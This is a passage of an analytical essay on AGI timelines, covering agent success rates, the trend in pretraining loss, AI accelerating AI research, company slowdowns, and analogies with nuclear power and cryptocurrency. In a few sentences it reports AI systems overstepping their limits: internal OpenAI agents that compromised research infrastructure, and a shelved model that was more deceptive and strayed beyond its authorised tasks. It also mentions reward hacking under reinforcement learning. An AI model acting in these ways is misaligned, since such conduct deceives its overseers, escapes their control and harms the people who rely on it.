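OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. If they had learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, the rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. They may also have started handing over harder tasks, in which case the figures understate the progress.

The odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks went from 23:77 to 46:54 in seven months, almost tripling. If the rise is real and the odds keep growing at the same rate, the success rate would reach about 71% in May 2027 and 87% in December 2027. That would transform the job of an AI researcher, but it would still be unclear who decides which experiments are worth running.

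People still come up with most of the research ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited every central idea in GPT-6 Astra to a human. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the pretraining researchers developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Researchers complained that agents lack "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are promising, but one had no confidence that people would keep that advantage for long.

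In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy and technology writer Ramez Naam draws a much more skeptical conclusion from the same data. He estimates that agents doing real work succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after a generous adjustment for unclear instructions and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. On METR's test, a model from early 2026 managed 4 hours at the same success rate. Naam also finds that the task length for real work is growing much more slowly than popular forecasts assume.

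Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times programmers who are new to the problem, and an expert on a familiar system may be up to ten times faster. But Naam's gaps are 33-fold and 41-fold, so this can't fully explain them. His 16 minutes and OpenAI's 46% are also compatible, because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. An employer who wants to dismiss her staff needs something like Naam's standard, or a stricter one, while a researcher who runs four agents at once and checks their work can manage with a 50% success rate.

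### How fast pretraining is improving

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, called a token, across an enormous collection of documents. In the second stage, developers train the model further with methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems.

To measure the first stage, they run the model on text it has never seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If *p*ᵢ is that probability for the *i*th of *N* tokens, the *loss* is

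*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

A lower loss is better. The loss, *L*, is also called log-perplexity, and exp(−*L*) is the probability that the model typically gave to the right token. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports losses measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, so it typically gave the right token a 37% chance. GPT-4's loss was 0.91, or 40%. When OpenAI reached about 0.76, or 47%, its model began solving open problems in mathematics one after another.

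*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses OpenAI published for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

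That doesn't mean AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. The loss ignores everything developers do after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, emphasizes. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities:

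| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed, but the score rose by 22 points because OpenAI had taught its models to reason step by step. Loss fell slowly between 2023 and 2025 partly because OpenAI was making most of its progress in other ways. The sevenfold figure compares 2026 with those years, so it exaggerates the change in overall progress. On OpenAI's version of a broader index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. On those figures, progress since August 2025 has been only about 17% faster than the rate Epoch AI estimates.

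METR has offered a hypothesis for why the loss broke its trend when two broad indexes did not. Models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The break may also be partly a measurement error, a possibility that worries the philosopher Toby Ord, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The test text was fairly small, and OpenAI has changed how its models divide text into tokens.

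Even so, the acceleration matters if it lasts, because later training builds on the pretrained model. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and spending on computing, and in smaller part to AI doing the research. He thinks AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. But testing an idea for training a large model may require an expensive experiment, whereas a proof can be checked in minutes or hours.

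### Whether AI is speeding up AI

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Since October 2025, the company's models had gained points on its capability index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

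That estimate is uncertain by METR's own account. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true speedup could be from 1.3 to 3 times, that the index favors tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

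In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason, and AI agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 looks similar, so it may be the same one-time gain arriving later.

If reasoning training caused the doubling, Anthropic's pace should now stay roughly constant, whereas if AI assistance caused it, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve. METR's view is worth taking seriously because METR saw evidence that the public hasn't, but another year of scores from several companies would be much more convincing.

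### Forecasts of AGI

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, shortened its forecasts sharply after METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its contributors expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. That is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks, which is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI.

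They start from METR's two estimates. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that, on a logarithmic scale, then AI alone has multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4%. They then tried several ways of projecting it forward:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their main model, limited to scenarios that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
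| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July to September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because they rely heavily on data from one company. Employees' estimates are especially unreliable. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, and METR treated this as very weak evidence. The second method would still partly hold if nostalgebraist is right, because it doesn't assume that AI causes further acceleration. But it does assume that research judgment improves steadily, which is the ability OpenAI's researchers find most lacking.

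The group has a mixed record. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, the group's 2025 scenario, and later revised the figure to 75%. That is quite good for such a bold forecast. But the dates move a lot. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's date for automating programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, and it might move back.

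Other people who follow the field closely are less sure. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. A simpler model, published by a METR researcher in February 2026, projected that AI would do 99% of AI research around 2032. Informed opinion now seems to range from 2027 to the 2030s and beyond.

AI researchers in general expected a much later date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Their combined answers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. They answered before reasoning models existed, so that estimate is out of date as a summary of expert opinion. Even then, their combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines would reach that level by 2027.

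Both forecasts leave out deliberate restraint, so their dates are evidence about what will happen without it. The survey asked researchers to suppose that science would continue without major disruption, and the AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues want governments to arrange such a slowdown, through an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement.

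### "Normal technology" and how people use AI

The best-known alternative to these forecasts is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. The essay separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products, each of which has its own limit on how fast it can happen. A hospital, for example, can't adopt a diagnostic system faster than its doctors, regulators and insurers come to trust it.

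They restated the argument in September 2025. They explained that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant or predictable, and that their view would hold even if AI began to improve itself. They think AI's benefits and risks mainly arise when people deploy it, which gives society many chances to intervene.

People have taken up AI very quickly, with more than a billion using it four years after ChatGPT came out. Yet in a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, only 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Companies can give everyone a chatbot in a week, but reorganizing work around AI takes much longer. Hanania says in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer to look at market indicators, while those who expect utopia or catastrophe listen to people in the industry.

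But slow profits are weak evidence about whether anyone will build AGI. AI research is one of the few fields that can adopt new AI tools with almost no delay, because the people who build the tools also use them. Agent use per OpenAI researcher rose from half an agent-workday per day in May to 5.7 in October. If AI research is the first field in which AI becomes superhuman, that could happen while most companies are still working out how to use the previous year's models.

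The claim about risk also looks weaker than it did in 2025. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still using internally compromised part of its research infrastructure, according to KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé*. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that AGI would take years to spread through hospitals and law firms, but a dangerous system could cause harm before then.

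### Money and chips

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and the main index of American chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. A long slump could delay AGI considerably, because investors pay for the computing. AI research has recovered from two earlier funding slumps, so a third probably wouldn't prevent AGI. Governments may also refuse to allow a deep slump. According to thezvi, President Trump intervened after the market dropped to get Jensen Huang reinstated as head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

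Anthropic depends heavily on continued investment. Its securities filing for the third quarter of 2026 reported $17 billion in revenue, an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, equal to about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. If growth stopped, the company couldn't pay for these commitments. But if it went bankrupt, its data centers would remain and its researchers could work elsewhere, so AI progress would be delayed, perhaps only briefly.

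Memory chips are scarce too. The market researcher IDC reports that supply agreements and AI orders already take up about half of the available capacity. AI companies have mostly outbid the makers of phones and laptops, who bear much of the shortage. More factories will eventually relieve the shortage, so it can delay AGI by months or a few years at most.

Developers have also learned to get more capability from the same amount of computation. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. That is less than ten times Aguirre's estimate for GPT-4, and the newer models are much more capable. These efficiency gains make a chip shortage less of an obstacle and a legal cap on training computation less effective than Aguirre hoped in 2024.

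### Companies slowing themselves down

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. Shelving it was real restraint, since the delay could have helped OpenAI's rivals. But OpenAI released a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, only a few weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra had been due.

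OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the July incident. When it became worried about Astra's hacking abilities, it cut the chips assigned to that family of models by 59.2% in a week, KultureGeek reports. Much of that computing power went to other models. A company can slow its most worrying project without slowing its research as a whole.

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is scornful of the postponement, because nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one, and Anthropic's products kept shipping on schedule. Skepticism is reasonable, although Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where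 a false statement carries legal risk.

The more ambitious part of Anthropic's plan is a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Three of the company's recent internal models finished training in July, August–September and September–October. The wait would be longer than the gaps between these models, so it could substantially slow, though not stop, any process in which each model helps to build the next.

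One company acting alone can't prevent AGI. Microsoft recently reported a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test, about the same as the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI stopped tomorrow, Microsoft would be some months behind where OpenAI is now, and Anthropic and Google wouldn't be behind.

### The White House accord and common limits

An agreement between companies avoids that problem. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Six of them have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors may delay a model's release if they find a problem with it, but the accord doesn't limit how capable a model can be, and any company can leave it. Trump also opposed the slowdown that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for that month. As it stands, the accord could cause short delays but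 couldn't prevent AGI.

Pachocki has proposed stronger measures. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that Pachocki wanted a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In November, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on a limit, based on pretraining loss and other measures, and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Sam Altman has suggested discussing the idea as part of the accord.

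Kaplan supports shared measures but doubts that loss should be the main one. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. It would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to seek rewards in unintended ways. He would combine several tests with resident auditors and a waiting period.

Pachocki intends his limit to be temporary, with development resuming once researchers reach the agreed milestone. But if they never learned to monitor such systems, and the companies kept their promise, the limit would be permanent. Of all the constraints on AI in December 2026, only this one could in principle prevent AGI, and no company has yet agreed to it.

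## What the comparisons can and cannot show about AGI

Nobody can tell from a chart of AI progress when AGI will arrive. The technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks this kind of uncertainty is why conversations about AGI keep turning to analogies. If AGI were like nuclear fission, he writes in *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), people would know what to expect and what to do. Comparisons with nuclear power and cryptocurrency are useful for some questions about AGI, but people often apply them to questions where they don't help.

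### What a counterexample refutes

People who cite cryptocurrency against the AI companies rarely spell out their argument. It might go like this:

1. Suppose that whatever technology executives confidently call inevitable happens.
2. Executives confidently predicted that cryptocurrency would replace banks.
3. It hasn't replaced them.
4. So the rule in step 1 is false.

A single counterexample is enough to refute the rule that a technology always arrives when executives sound sure it will. Their confidence alone is therefore not a good enough reason to expect AGI.

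A defender of the rule can answer that cryptocurrency needs more time. *Timing Technology* argues that many financial bubbles came from people who were right about the future but wrong about the date. Apple's Newton, a handheld computer of the 1990s, flopped, but billions of people now carry something much like it. The reply is fair, but it leaves the prediction without a deadline, and Borretti complained that such predictions give no guidance on what to do now.

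The argument also stops at step 4. Concluding that AGI won't arrive would require the opposite rule, that whatever executives confidently predict fails to happen. That rule is false too, since plenty of executives correctly predicted that most people would use the internet. Evans says one of the most basic fallacies in predicting technology is to argue that because people were wrong about one thing, they must be wrong about another.

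In an earlier essay, *Not even wrong* (2020), he describes the same mistake in reverse. People dismissed airplanes, cars and personal computers as toys, so an enthusiast may take ridicule of a new gadget as a good sign. But people also ridiculed many gadgets that deserved it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) acknowledges this problem. Experts who called flight impossible had failed to imagine a path to it, but a forecaster can just as easily fail to imagine an obstacle.

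### How much a confident claim is worth

Confident claims could still be evidence even though they are sometimes wrong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people call 80% of the technologies that eventually arrive inevitable, and 40% of those that never do. Someone starts out thinking that a technology has a 50% chance of arriving, then hears people call it inevitable. By Bayes' theorem, the chance is now

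(0.8 × 0.5)/(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4/0.6 = 67%.

Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so 40% and 20% would give the same answer. The table shows how the 50% changes with other rates.

| Called inevitable, among technologies that arrive | Called inevitable, among those that don't | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 100% |
| 80% | 8% | 91% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 40% | 80% | 33% |

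The rule about executives holds only in the top row. One counterexample rules out that row but none of the others, including the one where a confident claim is excellent evidence. If people make such claims equally often about successes and failures, the claims aren't evidence either way. They could even count against a technology if promoters with little to show for their work tend to talk the most.

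Ron Belmont's question about what the executives stand to gain is relevant here because an executive who would call his product inevitable whether or not it was going to work gives listeners no evidence that it will. That is a reason to ignore his claim, but not to believe the opposite.

Repeating a claim adds less evidence than it seems to. If ten people each made the claim independently, and each one doubled the odds that it was true, odds of 1 to 1 would become 1,024 to 1. But AI executives read the same research, hire from one another and raise money from the same investors. If nine of the ten are repeating the first, the odds rise only to 2 to 1.

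The calculation also depends on what counts as a technology arriving. Nuclear power and cryptocurrency both arrived if building a working version is enough, but neither did if nuclear power had to supply most of the world's electricity and cryptocurrency had to replace the banks.

### Lists of failures and lists of successes

Nobody has measured the two rates in the example. Famous cases are a poor basis for estimating them, because people usually choose those cases for how they ended.

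Maas's list of abandoned technologies had the same weakness. If people had called 1,000 technologies inevitable, a skeptic could list 20 failures whether 300 or 900 of them had failed. An enthusiast's list of the car, the telephone and the internet has the same problem. To estimate a base rate, researchers have to choose cases by a rule that ignores the outcome, as Albright did by scoring every item on a list from 1967.

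Research on forecasting suggests that analogies can help when people use them carefully. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions people would make in eight conflicts. The experts listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each was and matched its outcome to a possible outcome of the conflict they were predicting. An administrator could then derive a forecast from their answers. Experts without this procedure were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. With it, they were right 46% of the time, and those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time.

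Green and Armstrong later tried something similar on global warming, with much worse results. They collected 26 past alarms about harm from human activity and planned to use their outcomes to forecast how the climate alarm would turn out. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach, but in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013) he looked up the two alarms he knew something about. One was over radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and, by the usual estimate, causes several thousand cancers a year in the United States. Green and Armstrong had coded the forecast of harm as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon was good for people. One of Gelman's readers then noticed that Green and Armstrong hadn't rated any of the 26 forecasts as accurate.

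With a list like that, the method was bound to predict that the climate alarm was false, whatever the climate was doing. Gelman also objected that the harm from radon has a clear upper limit, while the harm from climate change may not. Both criticisms also apply to a list of overhyped technologies compiled to show that AGI is hype.

### Which class does AGI belong to?

Even a fair list of comparisons depends on the category chosen for it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that to find the probability of a single event, one must first put it in a reference class, and that the same event fits into many classes with different probabilities. For example, a 50-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons is both a smoker and a marathon runner, and an insurer would charge those two groups different prices.

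Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this difficulty affects most theories of what probability is, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) replies that the difficulty isn't really a problem, and connects it with the idea that the right way to classify things depends on one's goals. That idea is useful here, because an investor wondering how fast offices will adopt AGI and a diplomat wondering whether a treaty could prevent it should look at different precedents.

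| Reference class | What it suggests about AGI |
|---|---|
| Energy technologies | Somebody builds it, and then costs, demand and politics determine how much of it there is |
| Financial software | It is easy to copy, but most customers keep what they already have |
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | Almost everyone adopts it, over several decades |
| Weapons | Rivals race to build the first one, and may later agree to limit the number |
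| Long-standing scientific goals, such as flight | Somebody may succeed after generations of failure, but nobody can say when |

Fisher and Severini note that economists often treat AI as a general-purpose technology. But a technology counts as general-purpose only once it has spread through the whole economy, so a forecaster who uses this class to predict that AGI will spread has assumed her conclusion. Comparing AGI to weapons is more informative about governments' motives, but the comparison fits only if governments expect AGI to give its owner a military advantage.

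Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of reference class. He used four classes to estimate the chance that AI researchers would build AGI in their first year of trying. The last column below gives the resulting chance of AGI by 2036, after counting every year from 1956 to 2020 as a failure.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
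|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
| Technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1 in 100 | At most 9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | At most 1 in 130 | At most 8% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | 6% |

Davidson considered the ambitious technologies the most relevant class. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. He admitted that he had picked fields that succeeded, and lowered his cautious estimate to allow for this. The conjectures had the best data, but he thought they were the least informative because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI. Forecasters often face this trade-off between relevance and good data, because the cases that most resemble AGI are few and hard to count.

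A critic quoted in *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at building AGI. *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* replies that the reference classes mostly determine the result of Davidson's model anyway. If so, a reader who would have chosen different classes has little reason to accept his answer, and Davidson himself said that other people using his method would get different results.

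Reference classes are most useful to people who make the same kind of prediction many times. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends that anyone planning a railway or a tunnel look up what similar projects cost, because this is much more likely to give a realistic figure than studying the plans for the new one. But it warns that the method can occasionally miss unprecedented outcomes, and AGI would be one. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* finds that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An insurer can check her prices against thousands of customers and correct them, but a prediction about whether humanity will build AGI can be checked only once.

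*Multitudinous outside views* points out that a forecaster needs some idea of similarity before she can choose which past cases to compare with AGI. To say that AGI resembles a reactor more than a smartphone, she must already believe something about what will make AGI hard to build or to spread. Starting from past cases may therefore not be more objective than starting from a theory of how AI works.

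### What the physicists knew about the bomb

Sometimes people understand a technology well enough to judge what it can do without precedents. In early 1939, physicists learned that a uranium atom can split in two, releasing about 200 million electronvolts of energy, while burning a carbon atom releases about 4 electronvolts. If every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 split, the kilogram would therefore release about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. Nobody would have guessed this from the history of explosives, which had improved only modestly since gunpowder.

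Physicists could also see how the energy might come out all at once. Each split releases two or three neutrons, which can split other atoms. If every split causes two more, the number doubles each round, and after about 80 rounds the reaction has split roughly

2⁸¹ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ atoms,

nearly all of those in a kilogram. Each round takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process takes less than a millionth of a second.

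This knowledge was more useful than any analogy, but it had limits. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. A bare sphere actually needs about 50 kilograms. They correctly concluded that a bomb was possible but badly underestimated how much work it would take. They also couldn't use physics to predict whether any government would pay for one.

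Evans argues that nobody has a comparable theory of general intelligence. He contrasts AI with the Apollo program, whose engineers knew how gravity and rockets worked, how far away the moon was and what would happen if they made the engines 25% bigger. He says Isaac Newton could in principle have worked out from the rocket's specifications whether it would reach the moon. But nobody, he says, can explain why people are better at general intelligence than dogs, or why large language models work so well, so developers can see AI improving without knowing how far it is from general intelligence.

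He wrote this in May 2024, and developers can now predict some things better, including, fairly well, how a model's loss will fall as they add data and computing power. But there is no theory for determining what loss, if any, would amount to AGI. Jakub Pachocki's threshold for further transformative abilities is an informed guess, not the result of a calculation like the physicists' in 1939.

The lack of a theory makes AGI hard to forecast, but not necessarily hard to build. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics in 1824. In the meantime, engineers greatly improved the engines, largely by trial and error. AI researchers could reach AGI the same way, and might not know how close they were until they got there. So Evans's point counts equally against being certain that AGI is near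 or that it is far off.

Evans doesn't always keep to this. Discussing whether governments could stop AGI, he says that nobody can ban mathematics and that over decades "it will happen anyway". He can't know that if nobody knows whether AGI is achievable with foreseeable methods. He may mean only that a ban would fail if AGI turned out to be achievable, which is a claim about politics.

A partial theory can be enough to judge whether an early technology could become practical. *Not even wrong* compares the Wright brothers' first airplane, which could fly about 200 meters, with the Bell Rocket Belt, which could lift a man for 21 seconds. Both were impractical toys. But nothing prevented the airplane from getting better, and six years after the Wrights' first flight, Louis Blériot flew one across the English Channel. The Rocket Belt burned almost a liter of fuel a second, so a half-hour flight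 would have taken nearly two tonnes of fuel, far too much for a person to carry. Engineers could see this in 1962 without waiting to find out how the technology developed.

For AGI, the most useful piece of partial theory is that human brains exist. They are made of ordinary matter and run on about as much power as a dim light bulb, so general intelligence doesn't violate any law of physics. Similarly, the existence of birds showed that flight was possible thousands of years before anyone built an airplane, but it didn't show that any particular method, such as flapping homemade wings, would work.

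It is also hard to tell when an approach has reached its limit. Evans suggested in 2020 that driverless cars might be stuck, with the last 10% of the problem needing some new invention. Waymo's robotaxis show that the technology wasn't stuck, though they are still a tiny share of American cars.

### What makes an analogy good

Without a full theory, people will go on using analogies, and some are better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example of a weak one. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like the earth, orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they might have inhabitants too. The similarities were real, but he had no evidence that any of them made life possible on earth.

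Counting similarities can even give the wrong answer. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps something lives on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the ancient planet was the more promising place for it.

The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two tests that avoid this mistake. First, the features the two cases share must be clearly connected, in the familiar case, to the predicted outcome. Second, the new case must not differ in a critical way that would keep that connection from holding.

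By Bartha's tests, the comparisons are relevant if the things that held back reactors, such as rising costs, adequate substitutes and political opposition, or the things that kept people using banks instead of cryptocurrency, could also hold back AGI. Other similarities between nuclear power and AI, such as enormous electrical equipment and a frightened public, are mostly irrelevant.

### Reactors, blockchains and AI compared

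The table compares the three technologies on the features that probably mattered most. Some of the entries are rough judgments.

| | Nuclear power | Cryptocurrency | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Yes | Yes, as a shared ledger | Yes for many tasks, but AGI doesn't yet exist on a strict definition |
| Is it getting cheaper? | Costs fell, then rose in most countries | Newer blockchains are cheaper to use, but cost was not the main obstacle | A given ability gets cheaper quickly, while total spending rises |
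| Are there substitutes? | Coal, gas, and now solar and wind | Bank accounts, cards and cash | Human workers and more limited AI |
| Who captures the gain? | Mostly the public, through cleaner air | Early buyers, exchanges and stablecoin issuers | Developers, chipmakers and users, in uncertain proportions |
| How visible are its facilities? | Very | Hardly at all for users, more so for large miners | Data centers are visible, but what they compute isn't |
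| Must it displace an incumbent? | Yes, once demand slows | Yes, to become everyday money | Not to be built, but yes to replace workers |
| Can it help to improve itself? | No | No | Yes, to a disputed degree |

The comparison with nuclear power is most useful for facilities and politics. Training the most capable AI takes large data centers full of chips from a few suppliers, so a government that wanted to restrict it would know where to start. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to transfer better if powerful AI continues to need large, easily tracked equipment. But a reactor is easy to recognize early in its construction, while a data center training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine, so inspectors would need access to the chips or software as well as the building.

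The comparison with nuclear power works less well for costs. Builders had to repeat most of the work for each new reactor, but once a company has trained a model, it can run another copy on any suitable chips. An AGI could still be expensive to run, but its developers wouldn't need to train it again for each customer.

Restricting reactors also slowed their improvement, because engineers learn by building them. AI Impacts is unsure whether this would happen with AI. A company that couldn't sell its models might have less money for research, but its researchers could keep using and improving them in private.

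The biggest difference may be how much failure a society can tolerate. AI Impacts notes that the risks of most technologies grow in proportion to how much of them people build. Someone worried about nuclear waste probably considers two power stations about twice as bad as one, so building half as many would solve about half the problem. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, rules that worked as well as those on nuclear power would still not be enough.

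Companies also have a stronger motive to build AI than utilities had to build reactors, because nobody paid the utilities for cleaner air. AI Impacts expects companies to keep more of the value that AI creates, and investors have since put large sums into AI on that expectation. The restraint in Italy and Germany is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it would be if their utilities had stood to make very large profits.

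Cryptocurrency resembles AI in how its promoters talk and in how easily people can copy the software. If someone leaked an AGI's trained parameters, governments would find them as hard to remove from circulation as Bitcoin's code, although running the AGI might take far more hardware. Both technologies also have to attract customers who already have something that works.

The main obstacle to cryptocurrency was that money is useful only if other people accept it. An AI bookkeeper would be useful to a company even if no other company had one. The company also pays its human bookkeeper every month, so it always has a reason to look for a cheaper replacement, while most people hardly notice what their debit card costs them. If AGI could do nearly any office job for less money, it would face weaker resistance than Bitcoin did. Adoption could still take many years, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

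Bitcoin's own network can process about as many payments per second as it could a decade ago, and it still has many of the problems that disappointed customers in 2015. AI has improved much more in that time, from mislabeling photographs to settling famous conjectures, and today's chatbots are very different from those of 2023.

The last row of the table is the hardest to find a precedent for. A breeder reactor can make more fuel than it uses, but it can't design a better reactor. AI already does part of the work of AI research, though we can't tell from the histories of nuclear power and cryptocurrency whether that share will keep growing. If it does, progress could become much faster than in either historical case, and if it stalls, AI will look more like other technologies.

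### Which part of a forecast each case should change

Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 60% chance of existing by 2035 and, if it does, a 50% chance of replacing half of all office jobs within another ten years. She therefore puts the chance of both at 30%. Then she learns how quickly Salvadorans gave up on bitcoin, and becomes more skeptical that people readily replace what they have. If she lowers the second estimate from 50% to 30%, the chance of both falls to 18%.

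Her 60% should stay where it was, because Bitcoin worked.

The IAEA's tenfold error in forecasting nuclear power is a reason for her to widen her range for how much AGI people will be using in 2060. The range should widen in both directions, since forecasts for solar power were far too low. Germany's closure of its nuclear plants is a reason to take seriously that some governments may refuse AGI even if it is useful. But Germany refused a technology that other countries already had. Human cloning, which still has no confirmed first case, is a better guide to whether governments could prevent the first AGI.

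Neither history is much evidence about whether AGI *can* be built. A skeptic on that question would do better to cite fusion power. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how fusion makes the sun shine, and governments have paid for research on fusion reactors since the 1950s. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put in, although running the lasers took far more. No fusion plant supplies a power grid. So a technology can be physically possible, well funded and very desirable, and still not exist after seventy years of work.

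Fusion is an imperfect comparison too. Each new experimental reactor can take decades and cost billions of dollars, while AI researchers can test many ideas in a week. But fusion researchers can measure how close their reactors are to producing more energy than they use, and AI researchers have no agreed way to measure how far they are from AGI.
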